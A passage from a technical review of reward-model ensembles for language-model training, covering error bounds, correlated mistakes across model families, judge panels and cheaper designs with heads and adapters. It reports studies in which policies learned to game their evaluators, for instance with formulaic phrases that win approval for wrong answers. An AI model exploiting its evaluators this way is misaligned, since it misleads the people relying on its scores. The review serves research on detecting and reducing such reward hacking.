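Disagreement among ensemble members is more useful when the error they share is roughly constant. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested language models that simulate human users and found that 58% of the error variance was common to all the models. Disagreement among them predicted errors in contrasts (differences between two estimates) better than errors in the estimates themselves. This makes sense because subtraction cancels an error that both estimates contain. Ranking two responses to the same prompt is also a contrast, so an error that raises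 both scores equally doesn't change the ranking. An error that depends on the response, such as a preference for length, doesn't cancel.

### How much a search can exploit

Suppose a developer runs best-of-n using the ensemble's mean score as the reward. Apart from any constant offset, the ensemble overstates the chosen response's reward by at most its largest mean error on any of the candidates.

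Afrin and Shihab bound the expected value of that largest error with a standard argument. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number t, it follows that

E[max z] ≤ (1/t) · log E[e^(t·z₁) + … + e^(t·z_K)] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·log K / v), which gives

E[overstatement] ≤ √(2v · log K)

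They also bound the loss in true quality compared with the best candidate in the sample. The chosen response scores at least as high as the best candidate, so its true quality can be lower by at most the difference between their errors. The expected loss is at most 2·√(2v·log K).

With σ = 1 and K = 100, the bound on overstatement is about 3.0 for one model, 2.8 for five models at ρ = 0.8, and 1.4 for five independent models. These are ceilings, and typical values are lower. If the candidates' true quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, the expected results can be calculated exactly:

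| Ensemble | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Selecting with perfect scores would give a response of quality 2.5. Five highly correlated models raise the expected quality by about 4% over a single model, while five independent models raise it by 29%. Afrin and Shihab simulated this normal case with up to eight members and 32 candidates. The overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the quality loss was at most 12% of its bound.

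Since v = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff is the effective number of members, the bound stays the same if log K grows by a factor of J_eff. A developer who accepts the risk of a best-of-100 search with one model could, at the same risk, search about 240 candidates with five models at ρ = 0.8, or ten billion with five independent models. The KL distance of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, so the distance can also grow by a factor of roughly J_eff at the same risk.

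### Where reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions

The bound requires fixed ensemble weights, scores on a common scale, and candidates drawn from a known distribution over which the errors average to zero. The candidates need not be independent of each other. The condition on rare large errors is the hardest to meet, and measuring the variance does not show that it holds.

Suppose every member overrates lists by one point, and 8% of the candidate responses are lists. The variance of this error is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07. With K = 100, the formula then gives a limit of 0.82. But 100 candidates almost always include a list, and a list's error is 0.92 above the average. The formula fails here because the error is rare and large, so v must be larger than the measured variance for the limit to hold.

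Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that choose each new candidate based on earlier scores. The errors must still average zero and satisfy the same limit on large values at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Policy training can violate this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the members overrate. If lists grow from 8% to half of the responses, as they did for the policies of Eisenstein and colleagues, the average error in the example rises from 0.08 to 0.5. The original bound treats this average as a harmless constant, but here training increases it. Developers would have to keep remeasuring the errors on new responses as the policy changes.

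### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of five published reward models, three based on DeBERTa (a small Microsoft language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, whose answers a program can check. The researchers then tested all 31 possible combinations of the five.

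Moving from one reward model to five raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and lowered the overstatement by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer has a quality of 1. The combining rule made little difference. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The mean of all five models chose a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 13 each, and CARE, a method intended to model the shared errors, for 11. The single reward model that had performed best on separate problems chose a correct answer for 9.

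These small differences are unsurprising, since only 3% of the generated answers were correct. The test covers one task and one very weak generator, so it provides little evidence about open-ended responses or larger policies.

An earlier test in the same paper used a reward model based on Llama as the measure of quality, with two small generators. Four members from the three model families had an effective number of members of only about 1.5. In best-of-32 sampling, going from one member to four cut the overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but cut the quality loss by only 10% and 16%. The test covered only one set of four members, so part of the improvement may come from adding better reward models to the weakest set.

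Another experiment used disagreement between reward models to choose training data. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on preference pairs from the prompts where the reward models disagreed most, and another on pairs from randomly chosen prompts. Over three training seeds, the disagreement method had an average advantage of 0.023, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The test is too small to show whether the method helps.

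### When the judge makes mistakes too

Another weakness of the estimate of 1.5 effective members is that it treats the Llama reward model's scores as true quality, when that model also makes mistakes. If the Llama model overrates a response by w, every member's measured error on that response is too low by w, which looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

If the judge's errors have variance τ² and are independent of the members' errors, they add τ² to the variance of the measured mean error and leave the disagreement among members unchanged. For example, if five members have independent errors of variance 1 and the judge's errors also have variance 1, each measured error has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1. The members then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective number of members appears to be 1.7 when it is 5.

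Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two judges. Measure member i's error against judge 1 and member j's error against judge 2, then calculate their covariance:

Cov(e_i − w₁, e_j − w₂) = Cov(e_i, e_j)

All the other terms are zero if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one judge whose error variance was 1, and 0.623 with two judges.

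Real judges may not meet these conditions. If both judges make the same mistakes as the members, those mistakes cancel in the subtraction and the ensemble looks more accurate than it is. This could easily happen when a developer trains the judges on similar preference data. An estimate based on learned judges can therefore be too high or too low, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

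The researchers tested two real judges, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. Their rankings of the same responses had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means they can't both be following quality closely on the open-ended prompts. On the math problems, the estimated quality loss from selection was 3.8 with one judge and 6.1 with the other. Because the judges disagreed, the researchers validated the correction only on simulated data.

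Checkable answers avoid the problem, but they require a generator that sometimes succeeds. In a coding test, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator passed none of the test suites, so there was no variation in quality to measure. For math answers, the researchers used 80 pairs of answers to calculate guaranteed upper limits on the error variance. The median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so all 855 limits were too loose to be useful. The researchers estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

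### How fast the average approaches the true reward

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Lucas Monteiro Paes, Natalie Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, gives a more optimistic convergence theorem. It concerns the best possible policy under a KL penalty with coefficient η. For a reward r, this policy multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^(r/η) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the policy optimizes the mean of J reward models, then as J grows, its true reward approaches that of a policy optimized on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

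The proof first shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical distance between the mean score and the true reward, measured on the initial policy's responses. It then expands the squared distance into J terms for individual members and J(J − 1) terms for pairs of members. The pair terms vanish because the theorem assumes two things about the members:

- They are independent draws from the same distribution of possible reward models.
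- For every prompt and response, the average score over that distribution equals the true reward.

If the members' errors are uncorrelated, only σ²/J remains. If they are correlated, the pair terms add σ²·ρ·(J − 1)/J, as in the variance formula, and the distance can't shrink below σ·√ρ. At ρ = 0.8, five members reduce the distance by 8% compared with a single member, and infinitely many reduce it by 11%.

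The assumptions that members are independent and that their expected score equals the true reward don't both hold for reward models that share a base model. If the base model and preference data are fixed and only the training seed varies, the members are independent, but their expected score is the true reward plus whatever error the base and data cause in every run. If we also treat the choice of base and data as random, the expected score might equal the true reward, but members with the same base and data are no longer independent.

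Averaging over seeds has also left other kinds of bias in place. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three random seeds. The biases varied from seed to seed, but their averages over seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the original fully fine-tuned model. The study used ordinary language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

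The theorem also gives little guidance on how many members are enough. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in the bound is at most e^(2/η)/η. That is about 7 when η = 1 but nearly 5 billion when η = 0.1, which is too large for the bound to be useful for any ensemble a developer could train. The paper's experiments compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the best achievable reward, but they don't test the theorem with ensembles.

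Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, but they describe one way it can arise. Suppose people compare answers that use a web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding 10 points to the score of every search-based answer then changes none of the predicted preferences, so the error doesn't affect the training loss. Ensemble members trained on these comparisons all lack the same information, and members with the same base will probably generalize in similar ways. The researchers suggest recording how strongly people prefer one response to another, but that alone would not fix this case, because the strength of a preference between two search-based answers gives no information about answers from memory. People would have to compare answers across the two groups or rate them all on one absolute scale.

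## Ensembles drawn from different model families

Eisenstein and colleagues reduced shared errors by pretraining each member separately, but their members still had the same architecture, text corpus and human comparisons. A developer could go further by combining reward models built on different companies' base models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The companies choose their own data and training methods, so their models might make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that answer questions or judge answers, and little from reward models trained on preferences.

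### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right because accurate models agree on those no matter how different they are.

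When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, since any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for both models.

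In a regression on the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Changing both therefore removed about a third of the agreement beyond chance. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

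More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, an average pair gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who picks the most accurate members will therefore tend to pick ones that make the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

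The measure treats all wrong options alike. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models can pick the same one more often than chance without having anything unusual in common. This makes it harder to tell why their errors overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option:

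κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if they had the same average confidence in the correct answer but made independent errors. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%, of answers. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is 0.40.

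"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba might not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

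In the same study, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Controlling for the answering model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An ensemble member that resembles the policy may therefore score its responses too leniently.

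### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers can also ask several language models for a verdict and use the majority or average as a reward. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides, using nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

On three datasets, the judges answered questions about how sentences relate. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The fourth test used response pairs from RewardBench. He recorded each judge's errors as ones and zeros, calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, and converted the average correlation into an effective number of votes with the formula from the previous section. He also simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but voted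 independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Best explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Response pairs (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so even an unlimited panel of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. Pairs from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, and these judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

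Item difficulty alone doesn't explain the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation dropped to 0.06. Some of the overlap could still come from the reference labels, because an item with a doubtful majority label counts as an error for every judge that rejects it. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed.

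All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on about 0.02%. Disagreement was still informative, since the panel's accuracy was only 63% when any judge dissented.

### Training a policy on four evaluators' verdicts

Training a policy against a judge panel is a harder test of the panel. Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts ran this experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The policy never saw the correct answers.

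In the first run, the policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training on the correct answers achieved. When the researchers continued training far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these phrases exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever it reads.

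They then averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" from four evaluators. One was still the policy itself, which kept changing during training, and the others were fixed models from different developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy again rose and then collapsed late in training. The paper plots the collapse but doesn't report its size.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm is −1.23, the same as if all four had given it 0.29. One very low probability is enough to give a response a low score, so a policy gains most from responses that no evaluator scores very low.

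The setup was also harsh because the training objective had no KL penalty, which even the cautious rules needed in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and because SmolLM3 was a weak member. When SmolLM3 was the only evaluator, the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined within the normal length of training.

Giving a single evaluator some of the correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. The checked answers presumably removed the policy's incentive to adopt a style that wins approval for wrong solutions, because that style would fail on the checked problems and the policy could not tell in advance which ones those were.

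### Estimating what the judges have in common

If several judges overrate long answers, a developer might try to estimate that tendency from their scores and remove it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model each score as the result of hidden quality, other hidden factors that affect several judges (confounders), and links between individual judges. For numerical scores, the method works as follows:

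1. Calculate the covariances between the judges' scores and invert the matrix. The inverse shows which judges are still related after accounting for all the others.
2. Split the inverse into a sparse part, which holds a few direct links between judges, and a low-rank part, which holds the effects of the hidden factors.
3. Treat the strongest direction in the low-rank part as quality and the rest as confounders.
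4. Weight the judges according to the quality direction.

A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It finds three groups of judges whose scores are independent once the hidden factors are fixed, then recovers those factors from how the three groups' scores vary together.

The researchers tested both versions on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest error reduction they highlight, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on one dataset, and the reduction relative to a plain average on that dataset is about 9%. Across the six datasets with numerical ratings, the average improvement over the plain average was 17%. On the six classification and preference datasets, the first version was less accurate than the plain average on three, including SHP, a set of human preferences, where it scored 54% against 63%. The second version beat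 the plain average on all six. A developer without labels would have to choose between the versions based on each version's assumptions.

They also gave judges wrong answers containing short phrases known to fool language models, along with the correct answer for comparison. Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the phrase. The second version of CARE accepted none for two of the six phrases, but still accepted 37% to 50% for the others.

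The proof in the previous section that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every judge also applies to CARE. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If they all respond to length more strongly than to quality, it will treat length as quality. When the assumption is in doubt, the researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which influence CARE has treated as quality.

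The theory for the first version also requires the hidden factors to affect the judges in roughly orthogonal patterns. Suppose four equally noisy judges all respond to quality with strength 1, which gives the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). The method can separate quality from a confounder with the orthogonal pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), but such a confounder raises two judges' scores and lowers the others'. A preference for length that raises all four scores equally has the same pattern as quality, so the method can't separate them.

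The strongest shared influence in a fixed set of responses may no longer be the strongest after a policy has learned during training to exploit the judges. Zhao and colleagues tested fixed datasets. In the best-of-32 test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, CARE did no better than the plain mean.

### Unequal members, different scales and separate tokenizers

Members from different families usually differ in quality, and a weak one can make the ensemble worse. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy on labeled items was only 0.2 points more accurate than a simple majority vote. The best single judge often beat the panel, but a developer needs labels to identify that judge.

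Kohli contrasts this with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), in which Pat Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, diverse models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. He argues that the results are compatible because the paper compared panels with the average judge, and a panel can outperform its average member but still do worse than its best one.

Scores from different families also need a common zero and scale, because each developer's reward model may use a different range. Afrin and Shihab convert each member's score s to (s − μ)/τ, where μ and τ are that member's offset and scale, estimated on data held out from search, training and final evaluation. Replacing scores with ranks isn't enough, because ranks don't show how far apart two responses are. The conversion doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

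Tokenizers, which split text into numbered pieces, are a further obstacle because each model family usually has its own numbering. Reward models built on one base model can share most of their computation and differ only in their final layers, but models from different families can't, because the same text reaches them as different sequences of numbers. The system has to turn the policy's output back into text, and each member has to process all of it separately.

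### How far family diversity goes

This evidence may mean that drawing members from different families helps a little and then stops helping. Models with different developers and architectures agreed on wrong answers less often, but still much more often than chance would predict, and the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. In the four-evaluator experiment, the policy eventually found errors that evaluators from several families shared, which fits this reading.

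The evidence may be too thin to show how much diversity helps. Kohli's comparison of same-company and cross-company judges includes only two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Each pair contains two different models, so neither represents an ensemble whose members differ only in training seed. On RewardBench, the task closest to reward modeling, the gap between same-company and cross-company pairs was 0.109, more than twice the gap on MNLI. Rentschler and Roberts compared four evaluators with one but did not test four built on the same base model, so their result doesn't show whether diversity delayed the collapse.

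The first reading is right that models from different families are far from independent, as all three correlation studies found in different ways. But the second is right about the size of the benefit. Measuring that benefit would take a training experiment that compares a same-base ensemble with a cross-family one, with equally accurate members and the same KL penalty, and none of these studies ran one.

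## What an ensemble costs, and cheaper designs with heads and adapters

Reward models from different families can't share weights, so an ensemble of them needs as many computing resources as its members do separately. Members built on one base model can share most of their weights, so some designs need only slightly more resources than a single reward model. In one design, the members share the body of the network, called the trunk, and each has its own small output layer, called a head. In another, each member also has its own adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a large network that stays fixed. Members become more alike as they share more weights, and an ensemble of near-identical members has little benefit over a single model.

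### Training, memory and scoring time

An ensemble can take more compute than one reward model to train its members and score every response, and more memory to hold their weights while the policy trains. In the table, k is the number of members, M the number of parameters in the base network, L the number in one output layer and A the number in one adapter. The weight counts for full models, adapters and heads come from *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*.

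| Design | Training | Weights in memory | Passes through the network per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| k separately pretrained models | k pretraining runs and k finetuning runs | k·(M + L) | k |
| k full models finetuned from one base | k finetuning runs | k·(M + L) | k |
| k adapters on one base | usually one full finetuning run, then k adapter runs | M + k·(L + A) | k |
| k heads on one trunk | one finetuning run | M + k·L | 1 |

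The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

W′ = W + U·V

Suppose W is 4096 by 4096, a common size in 7-billion-parameter models, and the adapter has rank 16. Then U is 4096 by 16 and V is 16 by 4096. Together they hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. Five adapters add about 4% to the size of W.

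At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 14 GB. Five full copies need 70 GB, most of the memory of an 80 GB A100 GPU. Adding five rank-16 adapters to one copy brings the total to about 14.5 GB, while adding five heads with 4,096 weights each takes 41 kilobytes. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, one 2-billion-parameter reward model took 9.34 GB on disk, so ten copies would have needed over 90 GB, whereas the ten heads used in the experiment had 2,048 weights each.

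Besides the reward models, reinforcement learning needs memory for the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy (for the KL penalty) and usually a value network that predicts rewards. The study that compared full models, adapters and heads could not run PPO with even three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models.

Adapters reduce memory use more than training time. Each adapter run still sends every comparison forward and backward through the whole base. It needs much less memory because the standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, in addition to the gradient. Full finetuning therefore holds about four numbers per parameter, while adapter training holds four for each adapter parameter and one for each fixed parameter. Heads on a frozen trunk need even less compute, because a developer can run the trunk once on each response in the dataset,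 store the features, and train any number of heads on them.

Adapters don't reduce scoring time either. An adapter in the first layer changes what every later layer receives, so each member needs its own pass. A developer could restrict the adapters to the last quarter of the layers and share the other three quarters. Five members would then take the equivalent of 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 passes instead of 5, but they could differ only in how they use the shared features. Dropout needs no extra weights. It scores the same response several times with random parts of the network switched off, but each score takes a full pass.

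Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured training and scoring times for a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. Training took about one hour for a single model and four hours for an ensemble of four. Scoring a batch of 32 responses took 382 milliseconds with one model and 1,544 with the ensemble, or 4.04 times as long. They also built an intermediate design that shares everything except the feed-forward layers. It has eight copies of each of those layers, and only some of the copies are active for any given word. This design took 1.5 hours to train and 2.39 times as long as the single model to score responses.

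How much an ensemble slows down a training run depends on how much of the run is spent scoring. A reward model scores a finished response in one pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token it writes, so scoring is often the smaller part of the run. If scoring takes up 10% of the run with one reward model, using five in sequence lengthens the run by 40%. Running them in parallel on separate processors avoids the delay but needs more hardware. When the reward model is about as large as the policy, memory is likely to be a tighter limit than time.

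### Heads on one trunk

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compared an ensemble of three full reward models to an ensemble of three linear heads on a shared trunk. Both ensembles used the lowest score as the reward. The team trained the trunk and heads together on AlpacaFarm comparisons with 25% of the labels reversed, then ran PPO with three seeds per method. The two ensembles reached similar gold scores.

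The heads saved more training than the number of ensemble members suggests, because they needed only one epoch (one pass through the data). The ensemble of full reward models failed to prevent overoptimization after one epoch per member and needed at least three, or nine in total. The team used three members partly because it understood earlier work to have found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues found four noticeably better than three. The team also suggests that extra heads might add more noise than useful diversity. A developer can easily test this, since extra heads take almost no additional compute.

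The shape of the loss limits how much heads can disagree. Suppose the trunk is fixed and turns each response into a list of features e. Head i has weights wᵢ and gives the score wᵢ·e. Its loss on a pair, with e⁺ for the preferred response and e⁻ for the other, is

−log σ(wᵢ·(e⁺ − e⁻))

This function is convex in wᵢ, so it has no separate local minima where different seeds could end up. Heads that train long enough on the same data therefore move toward the same solution. Plain gradient descent changes wᵢ only along the differences e⁺ − e⁻ in the training pairs, so each head keeps its random starting value in any direction where no pair differs.

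For example, suppose there are three features: accuracy, length and whether the response is a list. The responses in each training pair differ in accuracy and length, but never in whether they are lists. Three heads start with random weights of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on the list feature. After training, all three give the same weights to accuracy and length, say 1.0 and 0.3, but their list weights haven't changed. If a policy starts writing lists, taking the minimum score deducts 0.5. If a policy adds ten units of length, every head raises its score by 3.0, so no combining rule penalizes the change. Multiple heads can therefore flag a kind of response that the comparisons didn't cover, but not a bias that all the heads learned from them.

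Real trunks have thousands of features and real datasets have tens of thousands of pairs, so few directions are completely untested. Much of the remaining disagreement may then reflect how early the developer stopped training. One way to preserve it is to penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes this penalty in its head ensembles, along with the term that Eisenstein and colleagues used to give the members a common zero. Where there is a lot of data, it outweighs the penalty and the heads agree. Where there is little, each head stays near its start and they disagree. (The heads in this framework are small networks rather than single linear layers, so the convexity argument applies to them only loosely.)

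Linear heads also have a formula that makes training them separately unnecessary. If the heads' weights have covariance matrix C, the variance of their scores on a response is eᵀCe. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate a similar quantity from the training data. They add up e·eᵀ over all responses in the comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and call the total S here for short. The uncertainty of a reward is then

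U(e) = b · √(eᵀS⁻¹e)

where b is a constant that the developer tunes. Suppose S has the value 1,000 in a direction where training responses were common and 10 in one where they were rare. A response of length 1 in the common direction has an uncertainty of 0.03·b, and one in the rare direction 0.32·b, ten times as much. An infinite number of linear heads with covariance b²·S⁻¹ would have exactly this standard deviation. The matrix S⁻¹ takes up as much memory as one weight matrix of the network, and using it costs one small calculation per response.

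The method can be applied to any reward model that has already been trained, and it measures distance from the training data, which ordinary ensembles do poorly. But it measures that distance in the trunk's features. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network and treat the trunk's error as a constant, which they drop because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. In a real network, that error can vary by response. If the trunk gives an exploitative response the same features as a good one, any head will give both the same score, and U will also be the same for both.

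### Adapters, and a term that keeps them apart

Adapters change the computation inside the trunk, so two members can represent the same response differently. The team that counted the weights for each design expected heads alone to limit diversity, so it tested adapters as a compromise, using three members built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters performed poorly on a base that had never learned to score responses. The team therefore first finetuned the whole base with several heads on simulated preferences, then trained an adapter and a head for each member on human preferences. This fixes the performance problem but also gives every member the scoring errors of the shared first stage.

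GPT-4 judged the responses against those of a GPT-3 model. In best-of-n, with n from 50 to 200, the full ensemble and the adapter ensemble did best. In PPO, where the full ensemble did not fit in memory, the adapter ensemble did best. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions, policies trained against adapters averaged 4.35 (reported uncertainty 0.12) and those trained against heads averaged 4.20 (0.10). The gap is about the size of its uncertainty, so the evidence that adapters beat heads is weak. The paper's table also gives 4.16 for the full ensemble, although according to the text it couldn't be used in PPO, so it isn't clear what that row measures. Results did not differ significantly between using the mean reward and using a penalized mean.

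Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters with an extra loss term that encourages diversity among them. Each adapter has a matrix V that selects which directions of its input it responds to. They stack the five V matrices into one, which has the rank of a single adapter if the members are identical and up to five times that rank if they are all different. Gradient descent can't optimize rank directly, so the loss term instead uses the stacked matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) divided by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

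This ratio is √16 = 4 for five identical rank-16 adapters with perpendicular rows of equal length. If all 80 rows are perpendicular, it reaches its maximum of √80, or about 8.9. Random rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so five randomly initialized adapters start within 1% of the maximum. At the start, the term can do little except prevent training from making the adapters more alike. It also acts on the weights rather than the scores, so two adapters can respond to different directions and still learn to score responses in the same way.

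Zhai and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. For summaries, they used a 350-million-parameter reward model and preferences from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and for dialogue, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and human preferences. The ensembles trained 4.5% as many parameters as full finetuning on summaries and 1.25% as many on dialogue. On dialogue, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully finetuned model, 71.0% for plain adapters and 72.0% with the diversity term. On summaries, the three accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. The paper also reports calibration errors of 0.48 to 0.52, which are hard to interpret because a model that always predicted 50% would have an error of only about 0.2 by the usual definition.

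Their more relevant test measured disagreement as a policy moved away from its starting point. With plain adapters, disagreement rose quickly up to a KL distance of 50. That made it hard to tell good responses from the output of overoptimized policies, which typically had distances of 50 to 100. With the diversity term, disagreement kept rising gradually. The term therefore seems to have made disagreement more useful in the range where it was needed, even though it barely changed accuracy on summaries.

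When the policy optimized the mean reward of the diverse adapters on the summary task, it still overoptimized, and its gold score fell significantly. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' rewards prevented this fall. The paper's main comparison sets the whole method against a single fully finetuned reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the final gain came from the diversity term. The paper acknowledges that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time and that the penalty may be too conservative about good responses close to the training data.

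Adapters did much worse in a test by a rival team. Zhang and colleagues trained ensembles of five rank-32 adapters, both with and without the diversity method, and reported whichever did better on each dataset. They compared the resulting policies with those from their own method, AdvPO, which uses the last-layer uncertainty formula. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On dialogue, AdvPO won 65.5% of comparisons against the adapter ensemble and lost 19%, while against ordinary PPO with one reward model it won 31% and lost 20%. On summaries, it won 84% against the adapter ensemble and 75% against ordinary PPO. The adapter ensemble therefore appears to have done worse than a single ordinary reward model. One reason may be that the adapters' base model hadn't learned to score responses, a problem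 the earlier team solved with a full finetuning stage. Zhang and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own.

### Heads that report their own uncertainty

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, modified the heads so that each one outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of one score. They call the design a Bayesian reward model ensemble, or BRME. Training has two stages:

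1. They train an ordinary reward model with a single head on human or AI preferences.
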